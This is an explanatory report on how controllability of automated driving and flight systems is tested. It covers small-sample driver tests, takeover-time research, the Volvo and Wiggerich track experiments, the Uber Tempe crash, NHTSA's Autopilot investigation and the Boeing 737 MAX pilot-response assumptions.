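People can easily mistake the share of drivers who succeed in a test for the share of all drivers who would. Forster and colleagues give the example of NHTSA's test for distracting displays, which a display passes if 21 of 24 drivers keep their glances short enough. That is 87.5% of the drivers tested, but it shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 71% of all drivers would do so.

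### Good systems that fail

The 20-driver test often fails systems that most drivers can control. If 95% of drivers can cope with a fault, the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the system fails nearly two tests in three. The next table shows how likely systems of different quality are to pass when no driver may fail.

| Share of drivers who can cope | 20 drivers | 29 drivers | 299 drivers |
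|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | 1% | Below 0.1% |
| 90% | 12% | 5% | Below 0.1% |
| 95% | 36% | 23% | Below 0.1% |
| 99% | 82% | 75% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 97% | 74% |

A company whose good system fails has a reason to try again with 20 new drivers, but if it reports only the test that passed, the calculation for a single test no longer applies. A system that 85% of drivers can control has an 18% chance of passing at least one of five tests, and a system that 90% can control has a 48% chance.

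Forster and colleagues also advise against adding ten more drivers after one of the first 20 has failed, although 29 passes out of 30 would have been enough if the testers had planned for 30. If testers can add the extra drivers, a system that only 85% of drivers can control has a 6.6% chance of passing the test, above the 5% the testers meant to allow.

A larger test that tolerates a few failures is less likely to reject a good system. To show that at least 85% of drivers can control a system, Forster and colleagues recommend testing 59 drivers and allowing up to four failures, since some participants fail for unrelated reasons, such as misunderstanding a question. A system that 95% of drivers can control passes this test about 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the 20-driver version. A system that only 85% can control still passes less than 5% of the time.

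### How 85% came to support a 90% class

Engineers use the 20-driver test to support a C2 rating, which requires at least 90% of drivers to avoid harm, but passing the test shows only that at least 85% would. One defense is that 85% is a cautious lower limit, so if all 20 drivers coped, the true share is probably well above it.

Under the defence, 20 passes from 20 drivers support the 90% figure with 88% confidence instead of 95%, because a system that 90% of drivers can control has a 12% chance of producing that result. For a fault that could kill in everyday driving, passing by chance could lower the integrity level from D to C. Testing nine more drivers would restore 95% confidence, but it would also lower the pass rate of a system that 95% of drivers can control from 36% to 23%.

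The test cannot show that a fault belongs in C1, where 99% of drivers have to cope. Forster and colleagues consider studies with more than 100 participants impossible to conduct, and recommend expert assessment for the higher levels. "Impossible" seems too strong for a single important fault. In a track test by the German researcher André Wiggerich, each session took about 35 minutes and needed three experimenters. At that rate, testing 299 drivers would take about 174 hours, which is expensive but possible. But if one driver failed, the test would need 473 drivers in total, and the company might have to start again after changing the design.

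In practice, experts therefore decide between C1 and C2. Driver tests are too small to check their opinions at that level, and the BMW study gives little reason to think those opinions are more precise than other people's.

### What counts as coping

A pass also depends on the criterion the testers choose. Wiggerich, in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, applied the 20-driver rule to Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, meaning that it steers and controls speed while the driver supervises at all times. Drivers who had never used such a system followed another car round a track at up to 60 km/h for about half an hour. The car in front then swerved aside about one second before it would have hit a dummy vehicle standing in the lane. Autopilot could not avoid the dummy without the driver's help and gave no warning that it had reached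 its limit.

Three of the 20 Autopilot drivers hit the dummy. None of the 19 people who drove the same car without assistance did, so drivers in full control could manage the scenario. The difference in collisions was not statistically significant in groups this small, but the Autopilot drivers clearly came closer to a collision. The time left before a collision fell to an average of 1.26 seconds with Autopilot and 3.79 seconds without.

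Wiggerich set three pass criteria: no driver could hit the dummy, the average time left in each group had to stay above one second, and the experimenter in the passenger seat could not rate any driver's reaction as critical or dangerous. Autopilot failed the collision and rating criteria but passed on average time, even though half of its drivers hit the dummy or came within a second of hitting it. One cautious driver, who never had less than 6.3 seconds left, raised the average. Without that driver, it would have been about 1.0 seconds, right at the limit. Wiggerich doubts that a group average is a useful criterion and suggests the median or a lower quartile instead.

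In the Autopilot test, all 20 drivers had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, including the three who crashed. If testers had counted only those signs of readiness, an easier criterion, they would have recorded 20 passes and concluded that more than 85% of drivers were ready to step in.

A time limit can affect the result just as much. Forster and colleagues used data from an earlier study with about 20 drivers to check whether drivers got their hands back on the wheel within seven seconds. Every driver did when an alarm sounded, but many did not when the warning was only visual, and some took more than 20 seconds.

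Testers who set several criteria also have to decide how to combine them. Forster and colleagues suggest treating each criterion as a separate test, which makes it less likely that one person's mistake causes the whole system to fail the assessment. But the relevant figure for crash risk is the share of drivers who meet all the criteria. If five criteria each detect an unrelated kind of failure, and 90% of drivers meet each one, only 59% meet all five.

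A test can also fail by chance. If 90% of drivers could avoid the dummy, three or more in a sample of 20 would still hit it about 32% of the time. Wiggerich's result is good evidence that Autopilot drivers did worse than manual drivers in this scenario, but it does not show that the fault belongs in C3.

The experimenter's ratings correlated fairly well with those of a second rater who watched the videos (0.71) and moderately with the time left before a collision (−0.57, with worse ratings when less time was left). Raters can evidently recognise a poor response once they have seen it, but the experimenter knew who was using Autopilot, which may have influenced the ratings.

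### Surprise

On the road, faults occur without warning. Wiggerich's participants thought they were assessing the comfort of a new car. A helper hid the dummy in a tent beside the track until the last lap, and each driver encountered it only once. In the BMW simulator, by contrast, participants knew the aim of the study and had practised responding to the takeover alarm during the introductory drive.

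Warning drivers about a fault beforehand can change whether a system passes the test. If 99% of drivers can handle a fault when they expect it and 80% can when they don't, a test with forewarned drivers would pass the system 82% of the time, and a test with surprised drivers would pass it about 1% of the time. Both reports would show the same confidence calculation.

Testing ten faults this way takes 200 drivers, because each fault needs 20 who aren't expecting it. Even if 99% of drivers can cope with each fault, the chance of passing all ten tests is only 13%. Having the same 20 drivers try all ten faults would be much cheaper, but after the first or second they would be waiting for the next one. Ratings shifted on the second loop of the BMW study, which suggests that a single earlier encounter is enough to change how people judge a fault.

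Even when a test takes new drivers completely by surprise, they may not react as experienced owners would. Wiggerich's drivers had used Autopilot for half an hour. After months of smooth driving, owners may have become complacent, but they may also have learned where the system performs poorly. A test on beginners cannot show which effect is larger.

The formula *p*ⁿ also holds only if the testers draw drivers at random from the people who will use the car. Wiggerich recruited volunteers near the track through newspapers and social media. They were aged 19 to 68, and 12 of the 39 were women. If older or less confident drivers tend not to volunteer for a track test, 20 passes are weak evidence of how those drivers would manage.

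### Simulator or test track

A simulator lets testers stage dangerous faults safely and repeat them exactly. But drivers in any simulator know they won't be hurt, and in one that does not move, they cannot feel the car being pushed sideways. Galaske and colleagues assumed that the simulator would affect experts and other drivers equally, which is reasonable for comparing the two groups. A pass or fail test, however, depends on an accurate estimate of the share of drivers who would react in time. A simulator may overstate that share even if it correctly shows that one warning works better than another.

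Results from a simulator may not carry over to the road. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of a Dynamic Driving Simulator for ADAS Development*, Wei, Becker and colleagues (2025) examined the validity of subjective assessments of systems that guide a car within its lane, using a dynamic simulator, which moves with the virtual car. The study concerned professional assessments, so it bears more directly on expert reviews than on how surprised drivers react.

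On a test track, drivers feel a real car move and see a real object ahead, but the danger is still artificial. Wiggerich's track had no traffic except the lead car, and an experimenter sat beside each driver, which probably made some people more attentive than they are alone on a familiar commute.

### When drivers may look away

RESPONSE 3 wrote its code for systems that a driver supervises continuously. A Level 3 system drives by itself in certain conditions, such as on a motorway, and lets the driver do other things until it prompts them to take over. Wolter, Caccia Dominioni and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Vehicle Integration in the Code of Practice for Automated Driving*, argue that the older code no longer suits such systems. The driver may be reading or watching a film when the prompt comes, so a controllability test also has to cover the activities people are likely to be doing at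 that moment, each of which adds a condition to test.

The project they worked on, L3Pilot, produced a new code, the *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2022). It contains 155 main yes-or-no questions for developers. A "no" can be acceptable if the developers document their reasons. In the design phase, experts make a preliminary assessment of controllability on a prototype that should resemble the final system. For final approval, developers may rely on tests with customers, expert assessments or both.

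The section on controllability in the published short edition does not specify how many drivers must pass, so a company can approve a system on expert opinion alone. Nor does it specify how many experts the company should ask or how closely they should agree. A company that finds 20 passes hard to achieve may prefer to use a panel of its own engineers. Khastgir and colleagues warn that the industry already tends to favour lower integrity levels because they keep development costs down. Wolter and colleagues recommend involving independent evaluators from another department or a research institute, which would reduce that pressure somewhat.

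The new code includes questions that a single session with 20 healthy beginners would not answer. Cao and colleagues ask whether an elderly, ill or motion-sick driver could still control a failure, whether drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to the system's limits, and whether other road users can cope with a car that brakes or swerves unusually hard.

After sales begin, manufacturers are supposed to look for misuse and for driving skills that have faded from lack of practice. Cars on the road could eventually supply the hundreds of takeovers that a test track cannot, if manufacturers record successful takeovers as well as those that end in a crash.

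## How often do drivers recover when automation fails?

A manufacturer's controllability test may involve only 20 drivers, but published takeover experiments now cover thousands. Most of these experiments involve requested takeovers, in which an alarm tells the driver to take control before the automation reaches its limit. Fewer involve silent failures, which the driver has to notice unaided. Researchers usually measure how quickly drivers respond, but response time alone does not show how many avoid a crash.

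### How quickly drivers respond to a request

Takeover time runs from the car's request that the driver take control to the driver's first action, such as braking or steering. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. In 34 of the 520 cases the car made no request, so the researchers measured from when the hazard appeared. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

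Much of that range comes from how much time experimenters gave drivers. The longest average came from a study in which the car counted down from 60 seconds. At the other extreme, people in one study who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In studies that tested both a long and a short time limit, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer with the long limit. When drivers have time, they may check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking control, so a slow takeover does not always mean the driver struggled.

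Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds on average, and a visual-only warning added 1.41 seconds compared with one that included sound. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously.

Drivers took over one second faster on their second attempt than on their first. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove under several conditions, so many of the times probably come from drivers who had already practised. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for a year would respond more like a driver taking over for the first time.

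The averages also leave out people who never responded. If 18 of 20 drivers took over after 2.7 seconds and the other two did nothing, the study would report an average of 2.7 seconds, even though a tenth of the drivers had failed.

### Why the average is a poor time limit

Engineers use "time budget" to mean the time between the request to take over and the point at which the automation can no longer cope. If takeover times are spread symmetrically around 2.72 seconds, a time budget of 2.72 seconds would be too short for about half of all drivers.

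Takeover times are skewed because a few drivers take far longer than the rest. In 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12% higher than the median, the time within which half the drivers had responded. The next table uses that ratio to compare a skewed (lognormal) distribution with a symmetrical (normal) one, both with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.39 seconds.

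| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet acted, symmetrical times | Drivers who have not yet acted, skewed times |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds | 50% | 40% |
| 5 seconds | 5% | 7% |
| 7 seconds | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 10 seconds | Almost none | 0.2% |

If takeover times are skewed rather than symmetric, somewhat fewer drivers exceed a time budget set at the mean, but more than ten times as many exceed a budget of seven seconds. An engineer who knew only the mean and standard deviation and assumed symmetry would badly underestimate the number of very slow drivers.

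These percentages are illustrative, since drivers adjust their pace to the time available. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or to set a general time budget. They point out that averages miss extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that these may be the cases that lead to crashes. Studies with longer mean times also tended to have a wider spread of times (a correlation of 0.82), so conditions that slow the average driver probably produce more very slow drivers too.

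A driver who has touched the brake has only started to recover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and found suggested time budgets for taking over of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these allowed about 6 seconds beyond the 2.65 seconds drivers took to respond. Drivers need that margin to slow down or change lanes, and their steering may remain unsteady for some time afterwards. *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval* (Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues, 2021) reports that driving tends to be worst 10 to 20 seconds after a takeover and can take up to a minute to settle.

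Liang and colleagues found that results improve as the time budget grows but get worse when it is very long, partly because drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. They recommend that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. To do that safely, the car would have to recognise slow drivers in advance.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways while the driver does something else. It took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the car asks the driver to take over, it must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, normally at least ten seconds after the request began.

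The regulation's text cites no study to support the ten seconds, but the figure agrees with some of the research Zhang and colleagues describe. Walch and colleagues discussed 17 studies and concluded that ten seconds seemed adequate, while Radlmayr and Bengler considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. But almost all the evidence on takeover times comes from simulators, and some researchers now test much longer periods. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), drivers who had been asleep in a simulator had 30 seconds to take over.

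At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. It can give ten seconds' notice of the end of a mapped stretch of motorway, but probably not of an object that falls off a lorry. The regulation therefore requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent. The car must also stop if the driver does not respond, so its safety depends less on the driver than it would if the automation switched off after ten seconds. However, a car that stops in a motorway lane may still be hit from behind.

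### How many requested takeovers succeed?

Success rates can be much lower than response times suggest. In *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025), 118 people aged 20 to 60 rode in a simulated car that drove itself at 110 km/h. After they had read from a side screen for about six minutes, the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds away. An alarm signalled them to take over. Two faster cars were coming up in the next lane, so drivers had to brake hard, merge between them or wait for both to pass.

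Of the 113 drivers the researchers analysed, 63 (56%) avoided a collision. The researchers excluded five others because of technical problems or improper takeovers, which included failing to respond. Counting all five as failures would lower the rate to 53%. Most of the drivers who crashed had taken control but misjudged the traffic, and hit the first of the two faster cars.

The researchers chose this scenario because it was hard. In an earlier study with a similar scenario, 59% of drivers collided with another vehicle. We can therefore infer little from the 56% success rate about an ordinary request on an empty road. But the result shows how misleading takeover time can be, since a driver who promptly steered into an overtaking car would have a good takeover time.

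It was also hard to predict which drivers would crash. Each participant spent about an hour and a half on tests of attention, memory and coordination. The best model, which used some of those scores and the distance people drove each year, classified 80 of the 113 drivers correctly, compared with 63 for predicting that everyone would succeed. Drivers with better spatial memory did somewhat better, but those who were better at suppressing distractions and impulses crashed more often. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these drivers may have concentrated too hard on their reading.

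### Silent failures on a Volvo test track

The best-known experiment on unannounced failures, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), put 106 Volvo employees behind the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to drive itself almost perfectly on a track near Gothenburg, Sweden. None of the employees developed automated driving or worked as test drivers. The Volvo followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved aside about three seconds before the Volvo would reach an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag.

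In the first of three experiments, 30 participants received only brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked for the object by itself. Only one person steered before the automatic braking began. Eleven had looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time during the drive, and one was asleep when the object appeared. Nobody could crash in this version, so it did not produce a crash rate.

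For the other 76 participants, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. They also got more help staying engaged. The 16 people in the second experiment read a two-page manual about the system's limits and got reminders when they looked away for too long. The 60 in the third experiment had half an hour of training, usually some days beforehand, which explained that the car might not detect objects on the road. Half of those 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

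Reminders greatly reduced the long glances away, but 21 of the 76 drivers still hit the object, or 28%. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, break down the same crashes by group:

| Group | Drivers | Crashes | Share who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflatable car, hands free | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Garbage bag, hands free | 31 | 9 | 29% |
| Inflatable car, hands on wheel | 15 | 5 | 33% |
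| Garbage bag, hands on wheel | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| All | 76 | 21 | 28% |

Overall, 30% of drivers with the hands-on rule crashed, compared with 26% of those without it. The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance. Seven of the nine people who crashed under the rule had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before impact, and nearly everyone watched the road during the last two seconds.

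A sample of 76 drivers is large enough to rule out a high recovery rate in this scenario. If 90% of such drivers could avoid the object, the chance of 21 or more crashes would be less than one in 10,000. The true crash rate for similar people under the same conditions is probably between about 19% and 39%. Under ISO 26262, the fault would be rated C3, even though the drivers were alert and many had trained for it.

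The second experiment also included a fault much like the lane-centering failure that NHTSA's analysts rated "simply controllable" for an engaged driver, a rating that implies 99% of such drivers would cope. After 15 minutes, the car slowly drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers let it. Their cars stayed there for 8 to 18 seconds before steering back. The road was empty, so these drivers may have seen no reason to hurry. Sixteen people are too few for a precise rate, but 10 successes out of 16 is far below 99%.

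### Watching without acting

The drivers who crashed had mostly completed the first steps of recovery, since the object was visible and they were looking at it, but they did not realise in time that they had to act. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they realised too late that they needed to intervene, and several had expected the car to deal with the object.

The timing of the drivers' responses fits what they said. Pipkorn and colleagues found that about a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel during the approach, and about half never began to steer. None of them braked. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer sooner. The typical driver began to steer 1.31 seconds before reaching the object with the rule and 1.58 seconds before without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

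All 21 drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car's ability to handle the situation. Another 25 drivers with high trust avoided the object, so 46% of the high-trust group crashed, compared with none of the 26 who reported low trust. But all the drivers rated their trust after the event. Someone who has just hit an object without braking may report more trust to explain why they didn't brake, and someone who had to swerve may report less.

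The experiment had no comparison group driving without automation, so some of the 21 might have crashed anyway. But in Wiggerich's Autopilot test, which used a similar manoeuvre, drivers came much closer to the obstacle with the automation on than with it off. This suggests that automation caused at least part of the problem.

Holding the wheel may help more with other faults. Pipkorn and colleagues cite work by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which the car required drivers to hold the wheel if they had ignored warnings to look at the road. More of those drivers then corrected the steering when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. A driver holding the wheel can feel it turn the wrong way, but in the Volvo experiment drivers could not feel the fault through the wheel.

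### How production cars behave

The Volvo experiment used special software, but ordinary cars have failed in much the same way. In *An Assessement Approach to Assisted Driving Systems*, Grover, Avery and Tough tested ten models on sale in late 2018, all of which could steer and control speed under supervision. When a car in front swerved aside to reveal a stationary car, only one model avoided the collision by itself. Six gave a warning too late to be much help, and three did nothing. All ten handbooks made the driver fully responsible, though four manufacturers had put "pilot" in their systems' names.

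A takeover request can come too late to help the driver much. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes road tests in which two cars issued the request only about half a second before they left their lane. The shortest average takeover time in Zhang's review was 0.69 seconds. A safety analysis that treated these cases as requested takeovers would count a warning that the drivers could not use.

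Recent work also suggests that drivers supervising automation still respond later than manual drivers. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), drivers using hands-off automation began braking or steering later when a hazard developed and came closer to a collision than manual drivers, who mostly acted before the hazard had fully developed. Acting early can make a recovery easy, and drivers lose that chance if they wait to see what the automation will do.

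### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber had assumed that the operator would watch the road and step in when the automation could not handle a situation, so it had removed other safeguards. Its engineers had set the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever the automation was driving. They had also programmed the system to wait one second before responding to an emergency, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. In late 2017, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

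The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. After the programmed delay, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres away. The operator, whom the NTSB found to have been distracted by a mobile phone, looked up about a second before the collision and braked only after it.

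The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators too little and not doing enough about automation complacency. The car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Uber could have tested long before the crash its assumption that operators would pay attention, by reviewing recordings of ordinary shifts.

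Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car and monitored them in real time. It also removed the one-second delay and turned Volvo's emergency braking back on. Volvo had simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking active, and the car avoided the woman in 17 of them.

### The Autopilot investigation

Tesla told owners to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over from Autopilot at any moment. The cars checked this mainly by sensing force on the wheel, but drivers on the Volvo track and in Wiggerich's test had crashed with their hands on the wheel.

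NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 after several Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, its analysts had reviewed 956 crashes. They set aside about half, for example because there was too little information or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Among the crashes the analysts examined in more detail, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 and at least ten seconds in 19. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system that let drivers do so little.

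Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled about two million US cars in December 2023. A software update added more prominent alerts and more checks on the driver, and suspended the steering feature for people who repeatedly failed to pay attention. This recall relied on getting drivers to supervise better, whereas one in February 2023 changed how the software drove. The February recall covered about 363,000 cars with Full Self-Driving Beta, a more advanced system that could break traffic rules at junctions.

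The Volvo results give some reason to doubt that reminders are enough, because the reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and more than a quarter still crashed. Reminders may prevent other crashes, especially those in which the driver is looking at a phone. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the December recall had worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and owners could decline or reverse part of the remedy.

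NHTSA's count, like other crash records, omits the drivers who recovered, so it can't show how often drivers recover. The 211 crashes could have come from about 21,100 dangerous encounters if drivers recovered 99% of the time, or from about 750 if they recovered 72% of the time, as on the Volvo track.

### From the simulator to the road

Recovery rates on the road could be better or worse than in experiments. Only 5 of the 129 studies in Zhang's review used a real car, and people may respond less urgently in a simulator than they would on a motorway. Even on the test track, some of the Volvo participants who crashed said hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, for which they calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang's review. Those drivers may have been unusually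 well prepared, so their times are a poor guide to how ordinary owners would respond.

Experimenters also tend to stage difficult cases, because a hazard that everyone avoids reveals little about how drivers differ. On the road, many failures leave drivers more time or room. Drivers may also act early. Westerhuis and colleagues describe a simulator study in which drivers who expected the automation to fail took over before it reached its limit.

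Other differences cause experiments to overestimate how often drivers recover. Westerhuis and colleagues also cite research in which people looked away from the road for longer as they gained experience with automation. An experiment that begins with a briefing and ends after 30 minutes will miss most of that change. It will also miss drivers who are drunk or exhausted.

More realistic simulators would remove only some of these problems. In Zhang's data, the average takeover time was 2.67 seconds in the simplest simulators and 2.57 seconds in the group that combined moving simulators with real cars, so realism made little difference to how quickly drivers took over. Researchers can also copy real faults more closely. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) describes a simulated car programmed to make errors similar to those recorded in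 a Volkswagen and a Tesla on a winding country road. But neither approach reproduces the months of uneventful driving that come before most real failures.

Experiments are therefore better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often drivers will recover in a safety analysis. They give good reason to expect that drivers will respond faster to an audible request than to a purely visual one, and later when supervising than when driving. The 28% crash rate on the Volvo track comes from one manoeuvre, with about three seconds to respond. An engineer who wants to claim that 99% of drivers would recover from a similar silent failure would need evidence that drivers recover far more often on the road than on the track.

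## How did assumed pilot responses compare with what pilots did?

Airline pilots should recover from failures more reliably than drivers, because they train for emergencies, follow written procedures and fly in pairs. Aircraft designers rely on this when they rate a failure as less severe because they expect the crew to correct it. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case in which crews did not respond as designers had assumed. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators later published what Boeing had assumed about pilots and what three crews did.

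### What Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail. It acted when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with a trim switch on the control wheel. But if the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

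NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions that Boeing used to judge how dangerous an unwanted MCAS activation would be:

- Pilots readily recognise the unwanted movement and can counter it by moving the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots immediately relieve any extra force on the controls, for example by re-trimming.
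- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised for the failure.

Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for all its models and that they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. On this basis, Boeing classified unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic".

Boeing also had pilots experience the failure in an engineering simulator. Its engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn, feel the control column get heavier and watch the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, because they wanted to know how pilots would respond to the movement whatever its cause.

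In a real 737 MAX, a faulty reading from that sensor also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift. It also triggered alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator had one clear problem to solve, while an airline crew would have several at once and have to work out which mattered most.

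In March 2016, Boeing revised MCAS to improve how the aircraft handled at low speeds. Pilots tried the failure in the simulator again, and its classification stayed the same. After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that nobody had marked MCAS for extra scrutiny of how pilots would interact with it, so Boeing designed no tests to examine that interaction.

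### What three crews did

The aircraft that crashed as Lion Air flight 610 had the same sensor fault on its previous flight, when a different crew was flying and a third pilot was riding in the cockpit. The stick shaker was active for the whole flight. The crew recovered, but not immediately. They countered several nose-down movements with the trim switch before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. The crew then trimmed by hand until they landed.

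On flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew trimmed against each movement but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The crew never turned off the electric trim. They had been working on a different problem, unreliable airspeed. Chandra and colleagues report that the captain called for the checklist for it, but the first officer could not remember the opening steps and had trouble finding the checklist. The airspeed alerts were among the signs Boeing had left out of its simulator test.

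Flight 610 also shows why it matters whether pilots can counter a fault repeatedly, not just once. If a crew has a 95% chance of fully countering each movement, and the attempts are independent, the chance of countering 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Pilots can recover from a fault that keeps coming back only by finding a way to stop it.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the captain only partly countered the first nose-down movement by MCAS. He countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, which was the right step. With the electric trim off and the nose still heavy, they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level, and Chandra and colleagues report that the force required was too great to manage. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up trim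 commands, which suggests that someone had turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

The NTSB concluded that the three crews responded differently and that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. All three first trimmed against the stabilizer's movement, as Boeing had expected. But none immediately recognised a runaway stabilizer (one that keeps moving without a command from the pilots) and carried out the memorised procedure for it. A simulator test that showed only whether pilots could counter the movement would not have revealed this.

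### Where the four seconds came from

Boeing's analysis also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which pilots should have been able to overcome easily. On the accident flights, the first activation lasted nine or ten seconds, long enough to move the stabilizer about 2.5 degrees. BNN Bloomberg's *How a Dumbed Down Calculation Helped Boeing Certify 737 Max Jet* reports that Boeing and the FAA considered pilots' reactions only at 0.20 degrees per second, which gives 0.8 degrees in four seconds.

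The four seconds consist of one second to recognise a failure and three to react. Both figures come from FAA guidance for test pilots, who deliberately wait before correcting a failure so that the test allows for a less prepared pilot. The guidance allows shorter reaction times in some phases of flight. According to the JATR team, manufacturers seem to have used this delay to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. But unlike a test pilot, an airline pilot on an ordinary flight doesn't know which failure is coming or what to do about it.

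The JATR team found no studies that supported the one-second recognition time or the three-second reaction time. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could assume one second without evidence, even for a failure that was hard to notice. The three-second reaction time goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. As autopilots became more reliable, pilots had less reason to watch them, but the assumption stayed the same.

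Others had noticed the lack of evidence long before the crashes. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, quote a 1983 paper by Cooling and Herbers, who found no studies to support either the three-second delay or the one-second delay used for landing approaches. Beringer and Harris also mention a suggestion that the figures came from tests of airline pilots at an Air Force base in the 1960s.

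Boeing assumed that trained pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee. One response does not establish how often pilots respond slowly, but this pilot was better prepared than most.

### How long pilots take in experiments

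Beringer and Harris designed their FAA study partly to compare pilots' response times with those used in certification. They recruited 29 private and other non-airline pilots who had at least 300 flying hours, were qualified to fly on instruments, and had used autopilots. The researchers told them the study was about routine autopilot use, gave them a half-hour practice flight, and then had them fly a simulated Piper Malibu, a small single-engined aircraft. Four different autopilot faults occurred during the flight, 13 to 15 minutes apart.

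One fault rolled the aircraft at six degrees per second. Pilots found it among the easiest to diagnose, but they took between 1.8 and 107.1 seconds to disconnect the autopilot. Half did so within eight seconds and 69% within 13. At that roll rate, an uncorrected aircraft reaches a 60-degree bank, the limit in the certification rules, in ten seconds. Nine pilots first held the controls against the autopilot, so a late disconnection did not always mean the aircraft was rolling unchecked.

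The runaway pitch trim was closer to what the 737 MAX crews faced. Chandra and colleagues note that 24 of the 25 pilots the researchers timed took more than three seconds to respond. Only three used the best response, which was to hold down the autopilot disconnect switch and then pull the circuit breaker.

Airline pilots have more training and fly with a colleague, so they may respond faster than these pilots did. The simulator also did not move, so the pilots could not feel the aircraft start to roll, as they would have in flight. On the other hand, each pilot met four faults in just over an hour and had good reason to expect more after the first, whereas an airline pilot may go years without a serious autopilot failure.

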